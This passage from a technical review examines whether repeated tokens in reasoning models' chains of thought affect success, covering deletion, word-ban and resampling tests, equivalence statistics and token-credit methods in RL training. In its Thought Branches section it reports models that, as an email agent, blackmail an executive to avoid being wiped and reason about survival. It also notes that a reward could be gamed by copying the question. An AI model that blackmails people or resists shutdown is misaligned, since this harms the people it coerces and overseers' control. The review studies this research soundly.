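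Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few worked explanations from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before reinforcement learning. They used eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero:

| Explanations used | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
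| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The model seems to have lacked a usable way to reason about these puzzles, and outcome rewards alone hadn't led it to one.

The second remedy, adding one of the two scores to the reward, raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues checked the results with a stricter version that removed paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. A model can also raise its causal importance score by getting worse at answering early, though the accompanying rise in sufficiency suggests that the models didn't change only in this way. If models can reach the same accuracy with high or low causal importance, the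 score reflects how a particular model works rather than what the task requires.

### How early could a reasoning model stop?

Yu and colleagues started from small models that hadn't been trained to reason at length. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, applied truncation to four models that had. They split each correct chain into steps, inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking after each step, and looked for the first point at which the forced answer was correct. They counted every later step as redundant. They then repeated the test with GPT-4o mini reading the same partial chains. The table gives the average share of redundant steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH-500:

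| Model | GSM8K, same model answers | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini answers | MATH-500, same model answers | MATH-500, GPT-4o mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the model needed only the first step in at least half of its correct chains. This share was lower on harder problems, but it still ranged from 46% to 85% at the top difficulty level of MATH-500.

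These figures probably overstate the redundancy somewhat, because a single correct answer at an early cut counts as success even if the model would have answered wrongly at the next cut. The earliest cut also comes after the first step, so the figures can't show whether that step did anything or the model could have answered from the question alone.

Zhai and colleagues claim to prove that, when the reward ignores length, no policy with a finite average length is optimal. The proof fails in their own model, where a solution needs K successful steps and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A policy that keeps trying until it has K successes and then stops always succeeds, and it needs only K/p attempts on average. Useless steps after that point don't lower an outcome reward, as Biddulph argued, but they don't raise it either.

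### Do models need to write "wait"?

Banning a word while the model writes disturbs the text less than deleting it afterward, because the model chooses another word instead. Researchers ban a word by setting its probability to zero. Two groups tried this in June 2025 and reached opposite conclusions about "wait" and similar words.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found such words unnecessary. They stopped a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters from generating "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay", and reported that its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks went from 43.9% to 44.0% while its responses became 30.6% shorter. However, the six benchmark scores they list average 41.5% before the ban and 40.9% after it; four fell and two rose.

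*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) measured how much statistical information the model's internal state at each token carries about its internal state for the correct answer. This measure spiked at a few tokens, often words such as "so", "hmm" and "wait". Banning these words substantially reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while banning the same number of other tokens at random had little effect.

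The experimental designs explain much of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens. Normal responses to the hardest competition problems averaged more than 7,200 tokens, so many must have run out of space. The ban made some of these short enough to finish. Failures that Ding and colleagues blamed on excessive reflection or truncation fell from 86% to 37%. These figures appear to be shares of all failures. If so, other kinds of failure must have become more than four times as common, because accuracy barely changed. The ban may have helped and harmed the model by about the same amount.

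The peak tokens that Qian and colleagues banned also included "let", "since", "then" and "therefore", which a model uses to connect ordinary steps of an argument. Banning those could hurt performance even if "wait" were useless. Their comparison with banning random tokens is also weak if they drew those tokens from the whole vocabulary, since most tokens rarely appear in a mathematics solution. A better comparison would ban words that are equally common but never appear at the peaks.

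Qian and colleagues found that accuracy didn't fall steadily as they banned more words, and sometimes rose. The model can also replace a banned word with similar wording. When they banned "Wait", for example, it might write "But wait" instead. A small drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that the model did the same thing using different words.

Other results fall between the two. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ban in a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.1% and responses became 18% shorter. Removing the reasoning altogether reduced accuracy to 68.9%, so the ban removed about a quarter of the accuracy gained from reasoning. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) also reports shorter reasoning with acceptable accuracy. Its banned words came from the 15 most frequent in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on a mathematics competition, so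 they were selected by frequency rather than by their effect on the reasoning.

Banning a word comes close to testing whether it meets the definition of an idle token, because the ban compares the word with what the model would otherwise have written. But a ban removes every use of the word. If "wait" helps after an error but does nothing when the model repeats it a moment later, the ban measures only the combined effect of both uses. To test the repetition separately, researchers could ban "wait" only when it directly follows another "wait".

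Ding and colleagues also inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Xu and colleagues had found that repetition reinforces itself in older models, and the insertion result suggests that something similar happens with single words in a reasoning model.

### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, compared 16 models by deleting one sentence at a time from a finished explanation. Their *necessity* score is the share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer. Their *sufficiency* score is the share that produced the original answer when shown alone. These are some of the results:

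| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, sentiment of film reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, GSM8K | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| o4-mini, sentiment of film reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini, GSM8K | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the GSM8K problems with reasoning and 2% without, yet almost no single sentence was necessary. Basu and Chakraborty call this *scaffolding*, meaning that the model needs to write something but the particular steps are interchangeable. They describe o4-mini's reasoning as genuine because nearly every step seemed to matter.

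The sentiment results cast doubt on both conclusions. Each review is either positive or negative, so guessing would be right about half the time. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% without reasoning, and 0% when Basu and Chakraborty reworded the prompt to rule out a formatting problem. Being unable to reason wouldn't produce a score that far below chance. The model probably often failed to return a usable answer, which could also explain its 2% on GSM8K. Likewise, o4-mini should have recovered its original answer from a single sentence about half the time by luck, but did so only 1.6% of the time. Its high necessity score may be partly due to the altered prompt disrupting its output.

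Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, provide cleaner evidence of redundancy. They tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems, keeping only those that a model solved with reasoning and failed at least four times out of five without it. The reasoning as a whole therefore mattered. They then altered one step at a time in four ways:

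- deleting the step
- replacing it with "Let me think..." and enough dots to match its length
- replacing it with a paraphrase by another model
- replacing the model's internal state at that step with an average taken from other contexts

In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model reached the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to repetition in the chain. In one of their examples, a boy has $100 towards a $500 bicycle, and the statement that he still needs $400 appears several times in the model's reasoning. Deleting one of these statements does no harm because the others remain, though deleting all of them might.

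Some steps did turn out to be needed when they removed many together. They first cut each chain at the point where the model could answer reliably. They then removed steps one after another, keeping a removal only if the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five and was still reasonably likely to write the remaining text. With the best method of choosing which steps to try first, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and problem set.

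The steps outside that core may still be useful. Removing steps in random order left cores of 22% to 33%, only slightly larger on average. If two steps supply the same number, either can belong to a core, and the order of removal determines which one stays.

### Testing a step when its backup is gone

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes a way to detect useful steps even when other steps could also lead to the answer. It makes small random changes to the numbers in a step and measures the effect, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers changed too. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two effects.

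Suppose a model calculates 400 in one step and calculates it again later. Changing the second calculation may have no effect while the first is intact, but if the first is wrong, a correct second calculation might raise the chance of the right answer by 0.6. The score would be the average of these two effects, 0.3, whereas ordinary deletion would give zero. Changing numbers works for arithmetic, but a repeated "disclaim" contains no number, so testing it would need a different kind of alteration.

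Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, separated necessity from sufficiency for individual tokens. For a question x, a chain c and a correct answer a, they define

necessityᵢ = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x, c with token i's internal state set to zero)

sufficiencyᵢ = log p(a | x, token i's internal state alone) − log p(a | x)

In a test of a small Qwen model on 100 mathematics solutions, the two measures' token rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of tokens by one measure included 28% of the top 30% by the other, about what chance would produce. Zeroing a token's state in every layer is a drastic change, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it may disrupt the original computation.

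### Two errors in opposite directions

Removal tests can therefore go wrong in two ways. Unfamiliar input can hurt the model even if the missing token did nothing, which makes an idle token look useful. Redundancy has the opposite effect, because the rest of the chain can make up for a missing token that was helping. As a rough approximation,

measured loss = u − c + d

where u is what the token contributes when nothing can replace it, c is the part that the rest of the chain makes up, and d is the damage from unfamiliar text.

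Suppose deleting a token lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. The token may contribute nothing, with the disruption from deleting it causing the whole loss. Or it may contribute 10 points, with the rest of the chain making up for 8 and the disruption removing another 2. A loss of zero is just as ambiguous, because the token may contribute nothing or the rest of the chain may fully make up for its absence. The measured loss is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the token's usefulness unless researchers know something about the compensation (c) or the disruption (d).

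Resampling greatly reduces the first error, because the model writes the rest of the rollout itself after the change. Removing all copies of a step together reduces the second error, but it alters more of the text and so may add to the disruption.

Both errors could affect a test of o3's repetitions. Deleting one "disclaim" from a run of thirty leaves 29, which could supply nearly as much extra computation if the run serves that purpose. Deleting the whole run avoids this problem, but the unfamiliar gap could itself cause a small loss, as Jozdien noted.

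## What would show that a token is causally idle?

Resampling avoids much of the disruption that removal tests cause. It requires an exact definition of idleness and enough samples to distinguish a very small effect from no effect.

### Total and direct effects

Let s be the text up to a point where the model might repeat a word, and let a be the repeat. V(s, a) is the chance of success if the model writes the repeat and then continues freely. V(s, not a) is the chance if it writes anything else, with the alternatives in their usual proportions. The *total effect* of the repeat is

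Δ(s) = V(s, a) − V(s, not a)

The repeat is idle at that point if Δ(s) is zero. The true advantage of the repeat is (1 − p)Δ(s), where p is its probability.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025), a paper on how models explain their answers, points out that direct effects leave out any influence that passes through other variables. To measure a token's direct effect, we change the token, hold the rest of the chain fixed and see whether the answer changes. Suppose "wait" leads a model to recheck a sum and correct it. If we replace "wait" but keep the correction, the answer stays right, so the direct effect is close to zero even though the total effect, on which reward depends, may be large.

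*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) calculates both effects for an invented four-step agent. One step retrieves information, a later tool call matches it 90% of the time, and the outcome depends equally on both. The other two steps have no effect. Mahale changed the retrieval while holding the tool call fixed, but after that change the agent would have made the same call only about 10% of the time. A direct effect can therefore describe a sequence that the system would rarely produce.

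A total effect of zero doesn't prove that a step does nothing, either. In about one run in ten, the tool call did the opposite of what the retrieval indicated, and the two influences cancelled exactly. Similarly, a repeated word might prompt a useful check but use up space the model needs later. If the benefit and the harm were equal, the word wouldn't change the chance of success, so it would count as idle here.

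### Idle where, and when?

A word can also help in one place and do harm in another. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the model's answer. The word tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning before the jump, and to introduce a check or a restatement after it. If repeats added 3 percentage points to the chance of success before the jump and subtracted 3 points after it, a test that pooled them equally would show no effect. Researchers should therefore choose the groups in advance and test each separately.

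The effect can change during training too, so a test on the finished model can't show why the habit formed:

| Effect while the habit was growing | Effect in the finished model | Likely history |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accidental credit, drift, or spillover from useful uses of the word |
| Helpful | None | A vestige |
| None | Helpful | An accident that later became useful |
| Helpful | Helpful | A useful habit throughout |

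### Resampling in *Thought Branches*

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one chain of thought is not enough to judge what a sentence does, because the model could have written many others. The researchers tested four reasoning models in a scenario where the model works as a company's email agent and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence.

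Their basic measure keeps the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A | Sᵢ replaced) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ present)]

A is the model's final response, sorted into six types from acceptance to explicit blackmail. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

After an idea is removed, models often write it again a few sentences later. *Resilience* counts the rounds of resampling needed before the idea stops reappearing. A second measure of effect, *importance++*, uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

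Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences had a negligible effect on the decision. But if the model were equally likely to blackmail or not, a divergence of that size would mean that the probability of blackmail changed by about 2 to 4 percentage points. That change may be too small to matter for explaining blackmail, but it would still be evidence against calling a token idle.

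The researchers also inserted sentences expressing doubts, ethical concerns or alternatives. Some were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought, and the model produced others when resampled at that point. The handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had effects near zero, whereas the resampled ones reduced blackmail by up to 100%. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the inserted sentence were absent for 11.4% of the resampled sentences, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% of the others.

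On mathematics problems, however, the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences and only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Handwritten edits may therefore be less misleading in mathematics, but they still test the model on text it might never have written.

### A test for a repeated word

The same approach could test a repeated "wait" or "disclaim":

1. Collect rollouts in which the model repeated the word, and cut each one just before the first repeat.
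2. Sample many continuations from each cut, using the same sampling settings as in training.
3. Sort the continuations by whether the repeat comes next.
4. Compare how often the two groups reach the correct answer.

This works like a randomised trial because all the continuations from one cut share the same earlier text, and only a random draw decides whether the next word is the repeat. The sampling settings matter because some remove unlikely tokens. Macar and colleagues sampled from only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%, which could exclude a repeat with a 1% probability.

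The test should compare two groups of new continuations, one for each value of the step, rather than comparing new continuations with the original rollout. In Mahale's example, resampling everything after a step and comparing the result with the original rollout gave an idle step and the decisive retrieval the same apparent effect, −0.5. Comparing the two groups of new continuations would give an effect of 0 for the idle step and 0.9 for the retrieval.

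If the repeat has a 1% chance, only about 100 of 10,000 continuations will start with it. Researchers can avoid most of this sampling by controlling the first token. They insert the repeat in one group of continuations and ban it for one step in the other. The model writes the rest freely in both groups, including any further repeats. This measures the same effect as sorting continuations by their next token.

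Forcing a word into a response is safest where the model had a realistic chance of writing it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that forcing "Wait" whenever it was among a base model's five most likely next tokens reduced accuracy to 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Yet the model trained with reinforcement learning used the word about 5.7 times per response on its own. Cutting real rollouts just before the model repeats the word avoids most of this problem, because the model wrote the word there itself.

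The first repeat is also easier to test than later ones. After a long run of repeats, the model may be almost certain to write another, which leaves few natural alternatives for comparison. Mahale notes that if a step never varies, resampling always gives an effect of zero, however important the step is.

The continuations could also show whether a repeat changes the later text without changing the success rate. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures how much more often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is present than when the model replaces it.

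No published study seems to have run this test on a repeated word. Cheng and colleagues came closest by testing individual tokens. They ran 256 continuations from each point, which at 70% accuracy leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for any one token. Their averages over many tokens were much more precise, but don't show which tokens were idle.

### Sorting by what happens later

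Sorting the continuations by whether they contain a repeat anywhere, or a run of at least ten, might not isolate the effect of repetition, because reasoning that is already going badly may cause the model to repeat a word.

Suppose the model gets stuck in 20% of continuations. It succeeds 30% of the time when stuck and 80% of the time otherwise. It repeats the word in half of the stuck continuations and a tenth of the others, and the repeats have no effect on success:

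| Continuations | Share that got stuck | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| With a later repeat | 56% | 52% |
| Without a later repeat | 12% | 74% |

The repeats appear to cause a drop of 22 percentage points, but getting stuck accounts for the whole difference. Macar and colleagues give a similar example from a study of how a model judges job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision.

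Importance++ has this weakness too, because it selects continuations by what they leave out later. A model that decides against blackmail is less likely to write another plan for it, so continuations without a plan are more likely to be ones where the model had already decided against it. This could exaggerate the importance of planning sentences.

To test repetition as a whole, researchers could instead randomly assign continuations to two groups, banning repeats throughout in one and allowing them in the other. They would then compare the full groups, without sorting continuations by later events.

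### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose researchers sample 200 continuations per group and both groups succeed 70% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +9 percentage points, so the repeat could still have a large effect. An ordinary significance test assumes no difference, and it will rarely reject that assumption if the sample is small enough.

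An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof, as Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions* explains. It assumes that the difference is at least as large as a margin δ, chosen in advance, unless the data show that it is smaller. In an example from UC Davis Health, a new drug counts as equivalent if its response rate is within 10 points of the standard drug's 85%.

The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of −δ or lower and the other to rule out +δ or higher. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a tool for planning trials, gives a formula for the number of participants needed. For two equal groups with the same success rate p, it becomes

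n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² / δ²

where n is the number of rollouts in each group. At the 5% level, α is 0.05 and the first z is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true effect is zero, β is 0.2 and the second z is 1.282. With 70% accuracy and a margin of 2 points,

n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 9,000

The required number grows quickly as the margin shrinks:

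| Effect to rule out | Independent rollouts per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 360 |
| 5 points | about 1,400 |
| 2 points | about 9,000 |
| 1 point | about 36,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 3.6 million |

The test for a 2-point effect would need 18,000 continuations in total if researchers force the first token, or about 900,000 if they wait for a repeat that occurs naturally in 1% of continuations. The formula assumes that the true effect is exactly zero, and the test would need more continuations if the effect is small but real.

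The rollouts should come from many different texts. Sampling 100 continuations per group from each of 90 cuts would also give 9,000 per group, but those cuts might not represent other places where the model repeats the word. If the true effect varied between cuts with a standard deviation of 10 points, that variation alone would add a standard error of about 1 point to the average with 90 cuts, compared with about 0.1 points with 9,000.

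In their study of job applicants, Macar and colleagues used many chains of thought and resampled only once from each sentence. Even so, "Okay, let's see" had measured effects of −1.6, −1.2 and +2.0 points on the probability of an interview for three résumés. These figures come from lists of the largest effects, so chance probably exaggerates them, but they show why a 2-point effect is hard to rule out.

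A 2-point margin may still be too wide to show that a habit spread by accident. If a stumble has a 1% chance of occurring at points where the model succeeds 70% of the time, then by the earlier random-walk formula, a steady 2-point benefit would match typical random drift after about 50,000 visits to such points and exceed it after that. In a long training run, even a benefit too small for the test to detect could explain the habit's growth.

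Small effects can also add up within one rollout. When Macar and colleagues gave a model a misleading hint, the hint's influence on the answer usually built up gradually over the chain of thought rather than at any one sentence. Twenty repeats that each add 0.2 points could together add 4, even if a test with a 2-point margin found each one equivalent to no repeat. Banning repeats throughout the continuation would measure their combined effect.

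### Following the habit through training

To learn how a habit formed, researchers could give the same texts to checkpoints from different stages of training. Each text would stop just before a possible repeat, and the researchers would record the probability each checkpoint assigns to the repeat. This measures the conditional frequency without sampling. They could also use resampling to measure the repeat's effect at each checkpoint. If the probability rises while the effect stays close to zero, usefulness is unlikely to explain the rise, though spillover from useful uses still might.

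Kou and colleagues ran part of this test by tracking "wait" and chains of "wait, wait" through the training of OLMo-3, but they didn't measure whether the extra repeats affected success. Their error bars cover only the randomness in sampling responses, not differences between training runs.

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, one of the models Kou and colleagues studied, would be a good candidate for the full test. It was the exception among the 18 models trained from bases that hardly used "wait". Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, but after reinforcement learning it appeared 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than 100 times as often. Most uses opened useful-looking corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here". The same recipe on a 14-billion-parameter base left the word rare. Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller base already had a hidden tendency to use it.

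### Repeating the training

Accidental habits should differ between training runs with different random seeds. If each run had a 10% chance of picking up a particular odd word, the chance that four further runs would all pick it up would be 1 in 10,000.

The new runs need different seeds for sampling rollouts as well as for other parts of training. *Break Step* (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on text from the previous generation. When the same sampling seed was reused each time, phrases such as "You must be logged in" persisted and grew into a template. With a fresh seed each time, none of the ten most common four-word phrases in one generation were among the ten most common in the next. The experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, but reusing a seed could make an accident recur there too.

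The runs should also start from the same base model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from scratch with different seeds agreed less reliably about rare words than about common ones. Two separately trained base models could therefore favor different odd words before reinforcement learning begins.

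Even if different words emerged in each training run, that wouldn't prove they emerged by accident, because several words might serve the same function equally well. Kou and colleagues trained one small model with two seeds, and "wait" was absent at the end of both runs. But nobody appears to have repeated a run that produced an odd verbal habit to see whether the habit returned.

### Withholding the credit

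The most direct test of accidental credit is to train matched models from the same starting point, exclude the suspect tokens from the updates in some runs, and check whether the models in those runs still come to use the tokens more often.

If researchers left out only the updates to stumbles, each successful rollout without one would still make stumbling slightly less likely, so it would become rarer even if accidental credit had never made it common. They would therefore have to leave out the update at every point where the model might have stumbled, whichever token it wrote. Any remaining growth in stumbling would have to come from updates to tokens at other points.

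Even this test would remove deserved credit along with accidental credit, so if the habit stopped growing, researchers would still need to show that the tokens had no effect on success at the time.

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. It introduces TACO, a method that reduces the credit given in successful rollouts to tokens whose probability is much lower than is typical for the model in that context. One successful rollout contained stray Korean text and the word "Daisy" in the middle of a geometry problem. That rollout's advantage was 2.65, the value for a lone success in a group of eight.

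They compared several versions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with otherwise identical settings. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Credit for tokens in successful rollouts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full credit for every token (GRPO) | 28.6% |
| Reduced for unexpectedly rare tokens (TACO) | 31.7% |
| Zero for unexpectedly rare tokens | 29.1% |
| Reduced for randomly chosen tokens | 27.0% |

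The random version reduced credit at the same rate and by the same amount as TACO, so which tokens lost credit seems to matter. But the comparison measured accuracy, not whether odd tokens became rarer. Lou and colleagues also left the penalties in failed rollouts unchanged, and those penalties would make rare tokens less likely regardless of what had raised their probability.

Claude Opus 5.5 marked mistaken tokens in successful rollouts during ordinary GRPO training. The counts ranged from 1,942 to 3,119 across checkpoints in the first 50 updates. These tokens kept receiving credit, but they were only identified as errors, not shown to be causally idle. There was no matching count for TACO.

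Wei and colleagues measured the habit itself and found that, after training with edited rollouts, their models returned less often to an answer they had already given. But that training discouraged the habit, whereas a withheld-credit test would have to neither reward nor penalise it. No published experiment appears to have done that for an odd token.

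## Can training credit only the tokens that mattered?

The batching changes that Cheng and colleagues tested help accidental credit cancel out, but they leave every token in a rollout with the same advantage. A more direct remedy is to credit each token according to its contribution. Measuring every contribution by resampling would take thousands of continuations per token, so researchers look for signs that take less compute to measure, such as how surprising a token was or how much the answer changes without it.

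### Less credit for surprising tokens

Lou and colleagues' method, TACO, evaluates tokens by their rarity. It targets what they call *positive-credit contamination*, in which the model samples an implausible token, recovers and answers correctly, and the bad token gets the same positive credit as the good reasoning. The errors that Claude Opus 5.5 marked in correct rollouts show that this keeps happening during ordinary training, but the error counts alone don't show how much credit was misplaced.

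Lou and colleagues studied the effect on learning in an artificial problem where they knew the value of every action. At each step, the learner picks one of 100,000 actions. A few earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. One training method credits every action with the result of the whole sequence, as GRPO does, and the other credits each action with its own reward. Crediting actions individually worked better in every setting, and its lead grew with longer sequences, fewer good actions and smaller groups.

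The steps in this problem are independent, so the rewards from other steps are noise for any one action, and they average out. The experiment therefore shows how much uniform credit can slow learning, but it can't show the policy forming a habit that has no effect on reward, because every action affects the total.

For each token in a real rollout, TACO computes a *tail risk*:

r = E_{v∼π}[log(α · π(v | s) / p)]

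Here p is the probability of the token that the model sampled after the text s. The average runs over all the tokens v that it might have sampled, and α is set to 0.01. The average of log π(v | s) is −H, where H is the *entropy*, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. The formula therefore simplifies to

r = log(α · e^(−H) / p)

and the risk is positive when p falls below α · e^(−H). If the model is almost certain of the next token, H is close to zero and this threshold is about 1%. If it is choosing evenly among ten tokens, the threshold is 0.1%. A rare token therefore counts as more suspicious where the model was confident.

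A token with positive risk keeps only part of its credit:

w = 1 − λ(1 − e^(−r))

With λ at 0.9, a token at a tenth of its threshold probability keeps 19% of its credit, and no token keeps less than 10%. This λ is unrelated to PPO's λ. TACO applies the weight only in rollouts with a positive advantage. It adds almost no computation, because training already computes the probabilities it needs.

### A bias against the unexpected

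TACO doesn't measure whether a token mattered, and under it the updates to an idle word no longer average to zero. For example, suppose an idle word has a probability of 0.1% at a point where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one other word. The idle word keeps about 19% of its credit in successful rollouts but gets the full penalty in failed ones. Its average update is therefore negative, so TACO makes the word rarer even though the word does no harm.

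Useful rare words also get reduced credit. If the model normally succeeds 25% of the time, such a word would have to raise the chance of success to about 64% before its credit outweighed its penalties. Lou and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they set α to 0.1, which flags more tokens, and performance fell early in training.

*STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the harsher approach of removing *spurious tokens* from the update. It defines these as tokens that contribute almost nothing to a correct result but receive disproportionately large positive updates. In practice, it takes the tokens in successful rollouts that had a probability below 0.2%, ranks them by the entropy at the point where the model sampled them, and removes the 75% with the lowest entropy. This amounts to about one in every 10,000 tokens.

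STAPO keeps the other 25% because rare tokens in uncertain contexts may be useful exploration. When the researchers removed every rare token in correct rollouts, the model's outputs became less varied and its performance fell. Removing only the high-entropy ones also hurt performance. But STAPO still penalises the low-entropy tokens when they appear in failed rollouts, so direct updates can only make them less likely, even when they are useful.

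With the same sampling settings as in training, models trained with STAPO had higher average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks than those trained with GRPO: 36.9% versus 29.9% at 1.7 billion parameters, 61.0% versus 56.2% at 8 billion, and 67.8% versus 61.5% at 14 billion. Liu and colleagues also tracked entropy and the share of tokens their rule removed. They didn't measure whether the removed tokens affected success, although their definition depends on it.

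### Is the gain from better credit or smaller updates?

Rare tokens get the largest pushes, so reducing their influence could help even if they are no more likely than others to be idle. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, argue that these large gradients hinder the learning of common tokens, which matter more for performance. Lou and colleagues included a method of this kind, which simply reduces the weight of rare tokens, in their comparison. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on eight benchmarks in mathematics and science:

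| Model | GRPO | Rare tokens reweighted | STAPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.6 | 29.6 | 29.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.6 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 46.3 |

Reweighting did about as well as STAPO, so much of STAPO's benefit may come from more stable updates. TACO scored about two points higher, which suggests that context also helps. In a separate test on the smallest model, the full TACO method scored 31.7%, while a version that ignored context and used only probability scored 29.8%.

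STAPO's gains are much smaller in Lou and colleagues' experiments than in its own paper. Their training runs were shorter, and they appear to have removed only 20% of the rare tokens instead of 75%, so this may not be a fair test.

TACO was also more stable in long training. When Lou and colleagues doubled the number of updates, its accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising, while GRPO's levelled off and then fell. This is useful to developers whatever the cause, but neither accuracy nor stability shows whether the model learned fewer habits that don't contribute to success.

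### Habits that are no longer rare

Both rules stop working once a habit has formed. In the earlier example, the model stumbles 1% of the time. TACO's threshold at that point is about 0.95% and STAPO's is 0.2%, so the stumble is above both and neither rule reduces its credit. The rules would hold back a stumble that starts at 0.1%, but not one that the base model already produces 1% of the time.

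Both rules also mostly miss long repetitions. If a model has a 50% chance of repeating a word again after the first repeat, neither rule will treat the second repeat as rare. They could act only on the first repeat, and only if it was unlikely enough.

This makes one of TACO's diagnostics hard to interpret. During training, the average weight on tokens in successful rollouts rose from 0.996 to 0.9998, so the model was sampling fewer tokens below the threshold. Odd tokens may have become rarer, or some of them may have become common enough to clear the threshold.

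The two methods also assume that a rare token is most suspect where the model was confident, but the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. Its researchers tried Meta's rule for detecting gibberish and found that entropy spiked around the flagged tokens. The three most likely tokens there typically held about 70% of the probability, with the rest spread over many unlikely ones. The researchers concluded that the model had drawn one of these unlikely tokens by chance. STAPO could miss such a token because of the high entropy. TACO would lower its threshold, but should still catch a token with a probability of one in a million.

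The ZAYA1 researchers found the gibberish rule useful as an indicator, but not precise or sensitive enough for choosing which tokens or rollouts to exclude from training. They recommend preventing the problem with *min-p sampling*, which excludes any token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the model would never sample a token with a probability of 1% when another has 99%, so the unlikely token could never get credit.

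Min-p would also block useful rare tokens, and it wouldn't teach the model to avoid the stumble. The trainer has to leave out the blocked tokens when it computes probabilities, so their raw scores get no direct update. Anyone who later sampled from the model without the filter could still see the stumble.

### Masking a span and watching the answer

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, try to measure contribution itself. Their method works on spans rather than single tokens:

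1. A program finds up to ten spans in a rollout, such as calculations and sentences.
2. It replaces one span at a time with padding of the same length and computes the probability of the final answer.
3. It scores each span by how much the log-probability of the answer drops.
4. It rescales the scores within the rollout to weights between 0.5 and 4, and multiplies the advantage by them.

Tokens outside the spans have a weight of 1, and the answer has a weight of 1.5. The masking needs no new rollouts, but it made each training step take 32% to 74% longer.

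Khandoga and colleagues compared this with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and with two controls that used random or inverted weights. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after 500 updates, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Uniform credit (DAPO) | Weighted by importance | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4% | 84.3% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
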